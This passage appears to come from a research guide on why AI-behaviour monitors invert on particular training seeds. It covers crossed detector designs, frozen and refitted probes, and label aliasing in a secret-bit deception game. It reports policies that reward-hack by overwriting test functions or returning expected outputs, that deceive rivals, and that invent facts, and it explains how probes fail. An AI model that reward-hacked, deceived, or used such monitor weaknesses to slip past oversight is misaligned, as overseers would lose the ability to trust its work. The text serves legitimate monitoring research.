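They give three reasons for ruling out a bug. First, one formula produced every score, so a sign error would have flipped the results for all seven generators, but only two flipped. Second, the reversal appeared in the raw scores. The average similarity was 0.9465 for real photographs, 0.9568 for Stable Diffusion and 0.9531 for Wukong, while the other five generators were below the real photographs. In all 21 comparisons across three noise levels, whether a generator's average was above or below that of the real photographs predicted which side of chance its AUROC fell on. Third, a second script with fresh noise produced scores that correlated at 0.989 with the first set, and a separate program that compared images pair by pair reproduced every AUROC.

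These checks don't address sampling error, which scoring the same images again can't reduce. With 100 generated images and 800 real ones, the standard error at chance is 0.031, so Stable Diffusion is three standard errors below chance but Wukong is only 1.8. The results at other noise levels are more convincing. At noise level 0.3, the two generators fell to 0.149 and 0.169, more than ten standard errors below chance. At 0.01 they were above chance, at 0.534 and 0.598, whereas a simple sign error would affect every noise level.

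The argument that a bug would flip everything applies to policy seeds only if the same frozen monitor, label code and scoring script handled every seed. If each seed had its own probe or label file, an error could affect just one of them. Comparing raw averages also can't detect swapped labels, because the swap reverses the averages along with the AUROC and the two still agree.

For a single seed with 12 hacks and 44 honest solutions, a few lines of code can recompute the AUROC by checking all 528 pairs. The new code should start from the saved attempts and raw scores, because if it reads the same processed table as the original code, it will reproduce any mistake in that table.

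## Finding out which source of randomness is responsible

An inversion that remains after those checks could come from the policy, the detector or the data. In the invented list of five runs, each AUROC depends on all three, so the list can't show which one made seed 5 different. Researchers can find out by swapping one component at a time between runs and checking whether the inversion moves with it.

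### Testing every detector on every policy

The most thorough version of this is a crossed design. Researchers train several policies and several detectors, each from its own seed, then test every detector on every policy. They fit all the detectors on the same labelled episodes and freeze them before testing. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) used this layout for two sources of randomness within a training run, pairing every seed for the classification layer's initial weights with every seed for the data order. It sorted the rows and columns of the grid by their averages, which makes an unusual row or column easy to spot.

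For a monitor, the rows can be policy seeds and the columns detector seeds. In the first of three invented tables of AUROCs, every detector fails on one policy:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Policy 2 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Policy 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Here one detector fails on every policy:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
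|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| Policy 2 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Policy 3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

And here only one combination fails:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Policy 2 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Policy 3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

The diagonal is the same in all three tables: 0.96, 0.96 and 0.12. A team that used a new detector seed for each policy seed would see only those three numbers and couldn't tell the cases apart.

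The bad row suggests a problem with policy 3 or with the test episodes drawn from it, since all three detectors scored the same episodes. Sampling new episodes from policy 3 would distinguish the two. Even if the policy is the cause, the detectors may share a flaw because they were fitted to the same data. Different data might have produced detectors that work on all three policies.

The bad column clears the policies, because two other detectors rank all of them well. Something went wrong when the team trained detector 3.

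The single bad cell is harder to interpret. Detector 3 may rely on a feature that behaves differently only in policy 3, or the test sample may have been unlucky for that detector. In a larger table, it helps to calculate what each cell would be if policies and detectors had separate, additive effects, which is its row mean plus its column mean minus the overall mean. For the bottom right cell, this gives 0.12 in the first two tables and 0.48 in the third. The actual value in the third table is 0.36 lower, a discrepancy statisticians call an interaction. However, one AUROC per cell isn't enough to distinguish an interaction from noise.

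The design therefore needs several data splits. It is best to change the fitting and test episodes separately, because only new fitting episodes produce new detectors. If 0.12 persists across fresh test samples, the combination really is bad. If it then disappears when the team refits detector 3 on new episodes with the same seed, the original fitting sample contributed to the failure. Jayabahu likewise advises researchers to distinguish variation due to the fitting set, the training seed and the evaluation.

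Interactions can also occur inside a single training run. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained small language models on synthetic facts about cities, such as the distances between them, and then fine-tuned the models to calculate angles. No fine-tuning example mixed cities from the Americas with cities from elsewhere, but the test examples did. Across 278 pretraining seeds, accuracy on this test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another.

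To trace the differences, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with fourteen seeds each. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for models on the borderline of generalizing. They also took ten pretraining runs and crossed their initial weights with their data orders. A run's original accuracy didn't predict how its initial weights would do with other data orders, or how its data order would do with other initial weights. The result suggests that a team could trace an inversion to one policy seed and still find that neither the initial weights nor the data order caused it alone, although the models in this study were not monitors.

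### The cost, and a cheaper version

With *P* policies, *D* detectors and *S* splits, the full design takes *P* policy trainings, up to *D* × *S* detector fits and *P* × *D* × *S* tests. For example, three policies, three detectors and five splits take 3 policy trainings, up to 15 detector fits and 45 tests. Training the policies usually takes by far the most compute, but a team that wants results on three policy seeds has to do it anyway. For an activation probe, the team can run each policy over its episodes once and save the activations, and each test then takes only multiplication and addition. Tests take more compute when the detector is itself a language model.

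Testing a probe takes so little compute that Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, could compare AUROCs before and after an update in 2,520 cases using only two open models. For each of four monitoring tasks, such as detecting harmful requests or personal information, Duan fitted five probes at each of six layers and tested each probe unchanged on up to twelve altered versions of the model. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, reduced the AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning with small adapters did so in 43%. One badly trained adapter could have produced a bad row like policy 3's, so Duan independently trained more safety adapters and found similar drops. If adapters are enough to produce the behaviour of interest, training several is also a way to get more policy seeds with little compute.

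A team that can't train more policies can still learn a lot from the ones it has. If one frozen detector produced all five AUROCs in the invented list, its four good results already rule out a bad column. The team can then train two or three more detectors, confirm that they work on a normal policy, and test whether they also fail on the fifth policy.

If the team refitted the detector for each policy, it can swap detectors between policies without training anything. If the seed 1 detector works on policy 5 but the seed 5 detector fails on policies 1 to 4, the problem is in the seed 5 detector or the data used to fit it. If the seed 1 detector fails on policy 5 but the seed 5 detector works on policies 1 to 4, policy 5 is the more likely cause. For activation probes, the swap makes sense only if all the policies started from the same pretrained model, because separately pretrained models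 may use the same position in the activation vector for unrelated things.

The smaller version can explain one outlier, but it can't estimate how often a new policy seed would produce another. It also depends on good records. Jayabahu reports two runs on a reward-trained Llama model with the same episodes and the same rates of lying, in which the probe scored 0.881 and 0.815. The records don't show what differed between the runs, so nobody can tell what caused even this modest gap.

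### Detectors whose seed makes no difference

It is pointless to fill the columns with detector seeds when the detector is a regularized logistic regression. That it has a single best solution follows from the quantity it minimizes. Let *xᵢ* be the activations for case *i*, and let *yᵢ* be +1 for a hack and −1 for an honest attempt. The fit chooses *w* and *b* to minimize

½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σ log(1 + exp(−*yᵢ*(*w·xᵢ* + *b*)))

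The sum is large when the probe scores cases on the wrong side. The first term, half the sum of the squared weights, penalizes large weights, and *C* sets the balance between the two. When both classes are present, the whole expression is strictly convex, meaning its value halfway between two different settings of *w* and *b* is always below the average of its values at those settings. If two different settings both reached the minimum, the point halfway between them would be lower still, which is impossible. So there is only one best probe, and any solver that runs to completion will find it, apart from tiny rounding differences.

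This argument depends on the penalty on the weights. Jayabahu fitted some Gemma probes on about 350 conversations, with 3,584 numbers in each activation vector. With far more dimensions than examples, many directions can separate the classes perfectly. Without the penalty, a solver could then keep reducing the loss by making the weights larger, so there would be no minimum, and the result could depend on where the solver started and stopped.

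If a seed changes the AUROC of a regularized logistic regression, it must have changed the data or the policy that produced the activations. Duan's five "seeds", for example, each select a different 85% subsample of the fitting data. A crossed table for such a probe should therefore use a different fitting sample in each column.

Detectors with hidden layers can also vary with their initialization, so ideally one seed controls the initialization and another controls the data. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* varied both at once across five runs. Its monitors were adapters attached to the monitored model, and for those that used the original conversation, the standard deviation of AUROC was no more than about 0.01 on each of four models. If the two effects are independent, their variances add, so a total this small means neither affected AUROC much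 in those runs.

It also helps to check in the code what each seed controls. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* describes its reported spread as a lower bound because its seed never reached the data loader, and shuffling the data would probably have widened the spread.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers can fit a probe once and apply it unchanged to every policy or prompt (a frozen probe), or fit a new one for each (a refitted probe). Refitting alone can produce an apparent inversion.

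Jayabahu demonstrates this with an experiment in which the policy's weights never changed. Llama-3.1-8B played the secret-bit game under 15 wordings of the instruction about rivals, ranging from a suggestion to consider whether revealing the bit was wise to an order to lie every time. Jayabahu fitted a probe on ally conversations under one reference wording, froze it, and tested it on rival conversations under the other 14. For comparison, Jayabahu also refitted the probe on each wording's own ally conversations and tested it on the same rival conversations.

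The refitted probes had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 for the true bit, while the frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. The 0.080 came from the strictest wording, on which the frozen probe scored 0.986. Both probes classified every held-out ally conversation correctly under that wording, which is possible because the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical in those conversations. Someone who saw only the refitted results might conclude that a strict order to lie makes the model hide the truth.

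Differences in behaviour don't explain the gap. Under another wording, the model lied to rivals almost exactly as often, about 80% of the time, but that wording's refitted probe scored 0.998. Jayabahu found 12 pairs of wordings whose rates of lying were within five percentage points of each other, and the refitted probes' AUROCs differed by a median of 0.335 within these pairs. The frozen probe's AUROCs differed by a median of only 0.025 in the 10 pairs where it scored both wordings. The activations varied with the wording, especially in rival conversations from layer 16 onward, but not enough to invert the frozen probe.

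Fitting a probe on each of the 15 wordings and testing it on all 15 would fill a table of 225 cells. The experiment fills only the diagonal, with the refitted probes, and the rest of one row, with the frozen probe. Jayabahu didn't test other reference wordings, and a probe frozen on the strictest wording might have inverted on many of the others.

Jayabahu also warns that a frozen probe isn't necessarily the better measure. In one test, Jayabahu fitted a probe on both ally and rival conversations from a version of the game in which the prompt stated the bit. Jayabahu then applied the frozen probe to a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. On a Gemma policy trained by reward, its AUROC fell to 0.282, whereas a probe refitted on the new version reached 1.000. The two scores come from different sets of conversations, but sampling differences are unlikely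 to explain such a large gap.

A frozen probe tests whether an existing monitor still works, and a refitted one tests whether any linear probe can still find the signal in the activations. Jayabahu recommends reporting both. If the frozen probe fails on the outlying seed and the refitted one works, the signal is still there, but the old probe no longer ranks examples correctly. Duan found this pattern after fine-tuning, when retrained probes recovered most of the lost performance. If the frozen probe works and the refitted one fails, the team should check the refitting data. If both fail, the signal may be missing from that layer or may need a non-linear probe, though bad labels or too few fitting examples could have the same effect.

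Results are often mixed. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The score of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half the loss. According to the paper, these numbers don't show how much of the change came from the signal changing direction and how much from it weakening.

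### How much the fitting data can matter

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the largest published comparison of choices in fitting deception probes, found that one choice about the data outweighed all the others it tested. The researchers fitted probes on pairs of prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other to deceive. The same factual statement followed both prompts, inserted as the model's reply. The probe learned to tell from the activations which prompt the model had received.

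They trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the prompt pair, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens the probe used. An analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a set of results among the factors that changed, gave these shares of the variance in AUROC:

| Factor | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% |
| Layer | 2.7% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% |
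| Unexplained | 23.6% |

On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt pair accounted for 71.0%. Neither analysis varied a seed, so the unexplained share is not an estimate of seed noise.

The choice of prompt pair can even determine whether a probe scores above or below chance. On one set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, Natarajan and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.374 with a standard prompt pair and 0.697 with a pair about giving convenient but inaccurate answers. With about 84 honest and 125 dishonest replies, 0.374 is roughly three standard errors below chance. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of their specialized probes after seeing the results. But the monitored model was the same both times, so changing the fitting prompt between policy seeds could by itself cause an inversion.

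Shares of variance describe only the options a study included, so they can't be transferred to a new setting. They also obscure isolated failures. In the third invented table, a single combination of policy and detector fails, and no policy or detector is bad in general. The same analysis would still attribute about 25% of the variance to the policy, 26% to the detector and the remaining 48% to neither.

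The layer's small share may likewise reflect the narrow range that Natarajan and colleagues tested (layers 20, 25 and 31). Jayabahu included earlier layers in an experiment on Gemma-2-9B, training each probe to detect a deceptive instruction from one wording and testing it on four others. Four of the five wordings contained an obvious cue, such as "truth" against "falsehood". At layer 8, probes trained on any of these four scored at least 0.801 on the other three, while the probe trained on the wording without a cue scored 0.358, 0.721, 0.053 and 0.720 on the four with one. By layer 20, every pairing of training and test wordings scored at least 0.962.

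## Checking what the policy learned on the outlying seed

If every detector fails on one policy and works on the rest, that policy may behave differently. A new seed can produce a policy that hacks where the others are honest, or one that has stopped attempting the task. A detector's AUROC on that policy then comes from a different mixture of cases, so comparing it with the AUROCs on the other policies is a poor test of the monitor. A team can check for this by looking at what each policy does, without fitting another detector. Monitor readings can't replace this check, because Zhou and Tao found equally low readings in runs with very different hacking rates.

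### Ten runs of one coding experiment

Jiang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ten times in the same way and got three kinds of policy. The task was to solve short Python exercises from a collection called MBPP. Each prompt showed one test and hid the others. A solution earned a reward of 1 for passing the visible test, minus 0.003 for every 100 characters of code. This small length penalty favours hacking, because a program that just returns the answer expected by the visible test is usually shorter than a real solution.

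The researchers then trained ten more policies, subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty was ten times a probe's score, which was between 0 and 1. Like Zhou and Tao's probe, this one read the activations after an added exchange in which the model said it had answered truthfully. It had an AUROC of 0.978 on labelled solutions outside its fitting data.

After 120 training steps, Jiang and colleagues tested every policy on 60 exercises and gave it one of three labels. A policy had "collapsed" if it passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of exercises. It was "hacking" if its pass rate on the visible test was more than 30 percentage points above its pass rate on all the tests. Otherwise it was "alive and honest", shortened to "honest" in the table. The collapsed label is needed because a policy that passes nothing has no gap between the two rates and would otherwise count as honest.

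| Seed | Visible test, no penalty | All tests, no penalty | End state, no penalty | Visible test, penalty | All tests, penalty | End state, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 2% | hacking | 55% | 38% | honest |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | collapsed | 42% | 23% | honest |
| 2 | 97% | 2% | hacking | 47% | 37% | honest |
| 3 | 93% | 2% | hacking | 47% | 38% | honest |
| 4 | 98% | 2% | hacking | 0% | 0% | collapsed |
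| 5 | 0% | 0% | collapsed | 68% | 35% | hacking |
| 6 | 100% | 2% | hacking | 55% | 45% | honest |
| 7 | 100% | 2% | hacking | 92% | 7% | hacking |
| 8 | 90% | 2% | hacking | 45% | 35% | honest |
| 9 | 8% | 0% | honest | 52% | 27% | honest |

Of the ten policies trained without the penalty, seven hacked, two collapsed and one stayed honest. Of the ten trained with it, seven stayed honest, two hacked and one collapsed. The penalty clearly changed the odds, but the outcome of a given run still depended on the seed. A team that trained one policy with the penalty and one without would have had a 23% chance of getting the same label for both.

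Whether a seed produced a good policy depended on the training setup. Seeds 1 and 5 both collapsed without the penalty, but with it, seed 1 produced an honest policy and seed 5 produced one that hacked. A seed that gives an odd policy in one experiment may therefore not do so in the next.

Some of the labels are borderline. Seed 9 without the penalty counts as honest, but it passed the visible test on only 5 of the 60 exercises and fully solved none. Among the seeds trained with the penalty, seed 5 counts as hacking because its gap was 20 exercises, two more than the limit of 18. Yet it fully solved 21 exercises, while seeds 1 and 9, which count as honest, solved 14 and 16. A gap can also come from ordinary mistakes. In the researchers' larger experiments with Qwen3-8B, between 9% and 12% of attempts under strong penalties were honest solutions that passed the visible test but failed hidden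 ones.

A different rule would change both borderline labels. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* counts a run as hacking if hacks outnumber correct answers. If every solution that passes only the visible test is a hack, seed 9 without the penalty would count as hacking because it has 5 hacks and no correct solutions, while seed 5 with the penalty would not because it has 20 hacks and 21 correct solutions. That paper also counts collapsed runs as hacking, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Jiang and colleagues.

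These differences would affect any monitor tested on the ten unpenalized policies. Each of the seven hacking seeds had only one correct solution among 60, the same problem as in Zhou and Tao's run with 119 hacks and one honest solution. AUROC would be undefined for the two collapsed seeds.

### Hacking after the removal of every labelled hack

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes another experiment, in which four of ten Qwen3-4B policies learned to hack on LeetCode programming problems even though the researchers had removed every labelled hack from training. The prompt mentioned that a function named `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. If the model defined its own function with that name, its version replaced the real tests. A solution earned a reward of 3.0 for passing whichever tests ran, plus 0.5 if the code compiled.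 The seed set the order of the training data and the software libraries' random number generators.

The researchers used the true labels to screen the training data, excluding hacks from the calculation that updates the model. But they counted an attempt as a hack only if its solution passed the model's own tests and failed the real ones. The screening therefore left in some attempts that also replaced the tests. In some of these, the solution failed even the model's own tests. In others, the solution was fully correct, so replacing the tests was unnecessary.

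A correct solution that also replaced the tests earned the full 3.5, so training could reinforce the replacement along with the solution. Once a policy replaces the tests habitually, it will hack whenever it gets a problem wrong. Unlike a penalty, screening also gives the model no signal to avoid the hacks it excludes. The researchers offer this explanation, and in the run they show in detail, the two unscreened kinds of attempt made up most of the remaining data.

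This explains how hacking could break out under screening, but not why it did so on only four of the ten seeds. Chance early in training may have made the difference, though the experiment doesn't test this. If a policy happened to replace the tests in several correct solutions, it could start doing so more often, while in another run the behavior might never start.

Seeds also produced different results without a monitor when the problems were easier. All ten policies learned to hack on the standard problems, which the original model solved about 20% of the time, but six of ten did on an easier set, which it solved 49% of the time. The hacking rate changed little when the researchers continued the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps, so the other four policies were probably not just slower to discover how to hack.

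Seed differences may therefore be most visible in set-ups where hacking is neither almost certain nor very unlikely. A partly effective safeguard can create such a set-up. After a team adds one, some policies may hack as much as before and others hardly at all, rather than all hacking a little less.

This kind of variation also occurs outside language models. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 512 agents to find an object in a maze, changing only the seed. When they tested the agents on objects unlike those in training, several behaved unlike any other agent. A team that had trained only five or ten agents would probably have missed them.

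### A deception rate of one half

Two policies can have the same misbehaviour rate and still have learned different things. Jayabahu trained policies by reward to deceive rivals about a secret bit, and two of them had deception rates near 0.5. Each of these two gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Since the bit's two values are about equally common, a constant answer is false in about half the conversations, and the resulting rate can be mistaken for a sign that the policy has partly learned to lie.

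Splitting the rate by the true bit reveals the difference. The table shows the rates for three idealized policies:

| Policy | Lies overall | Lies when the bit is 0 | Lies when the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Lies at random half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always lies | 100% | 100% | 100% |

One of Jayabahu's constant-answer policies had the same base model and task as a policy on which the probe inverted. The probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.815 on the constant-answer policy and 0.056 on the other. A score that follows the policy's answer inverts when the policy reliably lies, as in Jayabahu's three-seed experiment, but a constant answer carries no information about the bit.

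The two runs differed in step size (how far each update moves the weights) and batch size (how many attempts each update uses), as well as seed. Their AUROCs therefore show that a probe can behave very differently on policies from two runs of the same task, but not that changing the seed alone can cause this. Comparing the full configuration files of the normal and outlying runs should come before any claim about seeds.

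A constant answer can also make a lie detector appear to invert. Suppose a frozen probe actually tracks the bit, giving higher scores when the bit is 1, with an AUROC of 0.815. If a policy always answers 0, it lies only when the bit is 1, so the probe's AUROC for lying is also 0.815. If a policy always answers 1, it lies only when the bit is 0, so the AUROC for lying is 0.185, even though the probe and its scores could be identical in both cases. Both constants deceive rivals equally well, so the seed could plausibly determine which one a policy learns.

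This example is hypothetical, but its results would look just like those of a monitor that inverted on one policy seed. Splitting the data by the true bit would reveal the problem, because each half would contain only lies or only true statements.

An average over several policies can mislead in a similar way. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues subtracted the probe's score from the reward without multiplying it by ten, and included some problems whose visible test was wrong. Late in training, cheats made up an average of 51% of passing solutions across six seeds, with a 95% interval from 18% to 84%. That interval implies a standard deviation between seeds of about 40 percentage points, when the maximum for that mean is 50. Some of the six policies must have cheated far more than others, so the average probably describes few of them well.

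### Policies that do nothing wrong because they do nothing

A misbehaviour rate of zero can also hide large differences. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming-contest problems with ten times a monitor's score as the penalty. They followed ten seeds for 360 steps, testing each policy on 60 new problems. This time the monitor read the activations the model produced while writing its code. At the end, none of the ten policies had a single solution that passed by cheating, but they were not alike:

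| Seed | Passes by cheating | Honest passes | Empty solution file | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| 12 | 0% | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| 13 | 0% | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| 15 | 0% | 13% | 2% | 85% |

The policy from seed 3 had almost stopped writing code, while the one from seed 12 tried every problem and passed the visible test on about a third of them. The policy from seed 15 also kept trying but usually failed. A monitor's scores on these policies could differ greatly just because one writes programs and another returns an empty file.

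The diagnosis can also depend on which checkpoint is examined. At step 120, the policy from seed 11 left every file empty and appeared to have collapsed. But at step 240, it left only 17% of files empty and passed 17% of the problems honestly.

Collapsed policies can return code or text as well as empty files. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that 12 of 670 training runs degenerated, meaning that correct answers fell below half the original model's rate without any labelled hacking. Some of these policies wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. Others printed "Hello, world!", filled the output with blank lines, or began a normal program that turned into random words in several languages. Much of this output is valid Python, so checking that the code compiles would miss it.

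A total score can rise while the behaviour gets worse. The same researchers trained a model to write short biographies and scored them for detail, factual correctness and quality, with detail counted twice in the training reward. Averaged over ten seeds, the score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 0.23 to 0.11. Even with the three scores weighted equally, the total rose from 0.96 to 1.46. Only the separate scores showed that the policies had learned to invent facts.

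### Checks to run on the outlying policy

A team should run the following checks on the outlying policy and on at least two normal ones, using the same prompts, sampling settings and number of attempts. The team needs the normal policies' results to judge whether a difference is unusual.

1. Measure the misbehaviour rate, and report the numbers of hacks, honest successes and honest failures separately. The team should also count the underlying act, such as replacing the test function, because the definition of a hack may exclude some instances of it.

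2. Split the misbehaviour rate by the true label, meaning whatever the correct answer was. If there is no secret bit, another property of the prompt may serve. For example, in a medical task from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, half of the patients' questions hint at a correct diagnosis and half at a wrong one. A policy that always agreed with the patient would be right about half the time overall, but nearly always right on one half of the questions and nearly always wrong on the other.

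3. Measure task success where the hack can't work. In the LeetCode experiments, the researchers disabled the loophole and measured how many problems the policy could still solve. They also changed the name of the test function during evaluation, to check that the policy hadn't just learned to write `run_tests` every time.

4. Measure output diversity across prompts that call for different answers. Useful figures are the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the share that are empty and the spread of lengths. Low diversity on one repeated prompt may be harmless, since a good policy should keep giving the right answer. Giving the same answer to prompts with different correct answers is the warning sign.

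5. Read a random sample of transcripts from each policy. It is best to mix them together and hide which seed each came from, because a reader who knows that a policy is the outlier will tend to find something odd in it.

Reading the solutions is necessary because automatic rules for spotting hacks make many mistakes. Jiang and colleagues tested a rule on 319 solutions that passed the visible tests. It flagged a solution if it failed hidden tests and its outputs were empty, constant or copied from the visible answers. The rule flagged 119, but GPT-5.4, the language model they used as a judge, classified only 82 of them as cheating. The other 37 were genuine attempts that crashed, timed out or printed a constant because of a bug. A policy whose genuine attempts often crash would therefore appear to hack more than it does.

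The judge also made mistakes. A person checked 305 labels from the main dataset, most of them the judge's, and disagreed with nine. In two of those nine cases, the judge had wrongly called a program cheating. Each program printed the same output every time, and that output was the correct answer for every possible input.

Language models can help compare more transcripts than a person could read. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes using one model to list features, such as an explanation after the code, that distinguished training-run samples from control samples. The model then merged similar features, and another model checked a larger sample of answers for each one. Manual review removed 8 of the resulting 80 features.

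A team could use the same method to compare an outlying seed with normal ones. But answers from one run aren't independent, as the researchers warn, so even a large difference in some feature may just be a quirk of that run. The team would still need to test whether that difference explains the inversion.

If the checks reveal a different mixture of cases, the team can match the cases and compute the AUROC again. For a coding policy, the team would compare the same kind of hack with honest successes on the same problems, leaving out empty files and crashes. If the outlying AUROC returns to the normal range, the mixture explains the result. If it stays inverted on matched cases, or if the outlying policy behaved like the others, the team can next examine what the monitor learned to detect.

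## Checking whether the monitor learned the wrong label

Several properties can separate a monitor's fitting examples equally well. Suppose every hack in the fitting data passed the visible test and every honest attempt failed it. A detector fitted to that data might detect hacking, passing or a mixture of the two, and in each case it would do well on held-out data of the same kind. But if a new policy produces many honest passes and failed hacks, a detector of passing will rank the honest passes as more likely to be hacks than the failed hacks.

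Jayabahu calls the extreme case perfect aliasing, in which two candidate labels agree on every fitting example, so it is impossible to tell from those examples which one the monitor learned. It is the best-understood explanation for an inverted monitor, and it can also explain how a probe with perfect validation results ends up with an AUROC near zero.

### Two labels that agree on every fitting example

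Jayabahu designed the secret-bit game to create this ambiguity and then remove it. In the main version, the system prompt states the bit, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for it. The user also gives a code, such as K for 1 and L for 0, which changes at random from trial to trial. The policy answers with one letter, and should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. These are the labels for two trials that differ only in who is asking:

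| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

The prescribed answer is the one the task calls for, whether or not the policy gives it. Without the random code, a probe could do well just by detecting which character the policy was about to write.

On ally trials, the truth labels are also the prescribed answers, so a truth probe fitted only on these trials would have the same weights as a probe fitted to detect the prescribed answer. Validation on ally trials therefore cannot show whether the probe tracks truth or the prescribed answer.

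On rival trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are opposite labels, so a probe with an AUROC of *a* for the true bit has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu checked 751 combinations of run and layer and found that the two AUROCs summed to one within rounding error (at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶). This identity follows from the labels alone, so the check confirms only that the code is correct.

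On rival trials, where the truth label and the prescribed-answer label are opposite, a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.01 is also a prescribed-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.99. The probe may simply have learned to detect the prescribed answer instead of the truth, so the low AUROC is not enough to conclude that the policy has learned to hide the truth.

### How a small difference could reverse the ranking

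A simple model shows how this could affect one seed and not another. Suppose a probe's score is

score = *A* × (true bit) + *B* × (prescribed answer) + noise

where both labels are 0 or 1 and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. On ally trials the labels rise and fall together, so the average score is *A* + *B* higher when the bit is 1 than when it is 0. On rival trials the prescribed answer falls when the bit rises, so the difference is *A* − *B*.

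To find the AUROC, take a random trial with bit 1 and a random trial with bit 0. The difference between their scores has a variance of 2, one unit from each noise term. The AUROC is therefore Φ(separation/√2), where the separation is the difference in average scores and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Here are three invented probes with the same total, *A* + *B* = 6:

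| *A* | *B* | AUROC on allies | AUROC on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.5 | above 0.9999 | 0.98 |
| 3.2 | 2.8 | above 0.9999 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | above 0.9999 | 0.02 |

Validation on allies can't distinguish these probes, although the first works on rivals, the second is nearly useless and the third is inverted.

The better the probe separates ally trials, the smaller the change needed to reverse it on rivals. If *A* + *B* is 20, changing *A* from 11 to 9 and *B* from 9 to 11 lowers the rival AUROC from 0.92 to 0.08. A modest difference between policies could cause this. Suppose the two signals lie in perpendicular directions in the activations, with equal noise in every direction. A linear fit then tends to give each signal a weight proportional to its strength. Each signal's contribution to the score is its weight times its strength, so *A* and *B* are proportional to the squares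 of the strengths. A ratio of 11 to 9 therefore corresponds to a truth signal about 11% stronger than the answer signal, and the ranking would reverse if the answer signal were 11% stronger instead.

A frozen probe has fixed weights, but a new policy can still change the strength of either signal along the probe's direction.

The model predicts a single inverted seed only if the seeds lie near the boundary where *A* equals *B*. If the answer signal is much stronger on every seed, they will all invert, and if the truth signal is much stronger on every seed, none will.

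### What happened in the trained policies

Probes fitted only on ally trials inverted on all three seeds of Jayabahu's reward-trained Gemma-2-9B policy, while probes fitted on ally and rival trials together ranked the rival trials perfectly. This result supports perfect aliasing as an explanation for inversion, but it is not a case of a single seed failing.

Other models gave similar results, with one informative exception:

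| Model and training | Lies to rivals | AUROC, fitted on allies | AUROC, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward (three seeds) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained by reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to lie | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained by reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

Like the constant-answer Llama policy described earlier, the Mistral policy gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Its ally-fitted probe had the same ambiguity as the others but ranked the truth correctly. Perfect aliasing therefore makes an inversion possible but not certain, as expected from the model with *A* and *B*.

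Whenever a model told allies the truth at least 98% of the time and lied to rivals at least 99% of the time, the final-layer AUROC was 0.056 or lower. The rate of lying to rivals doesn't predict the outcome by itself. A Mistral model instructed to deceive lied to rivals every time, yet its probe scored 0.970. That model told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so it hadn't followed the rule. The probe could therefore invert on a policy seed that learns the intended rule but not on one that learns a cruder rule.

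The ranking can also reverse between layers of a single policy. On the first Gemma seed, the ally-fitted probe was accurate in the middle layers, but its AUROC fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27. The labels and trials were the same at every layer, so the change came from the activations and the probe fitted to them. A monitor that reads a layer close to such a transition could be very sensitive to small differences between seeds. Plotting AUROC at every layer for the outlying seed and a normal one is a useful check.

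The true bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. No weighted sum of "prescribed answer" and "ally or rival" can reproduce this rule, so the probe fitted on both kinds of trial must have used some other signal to get its perfect scores.

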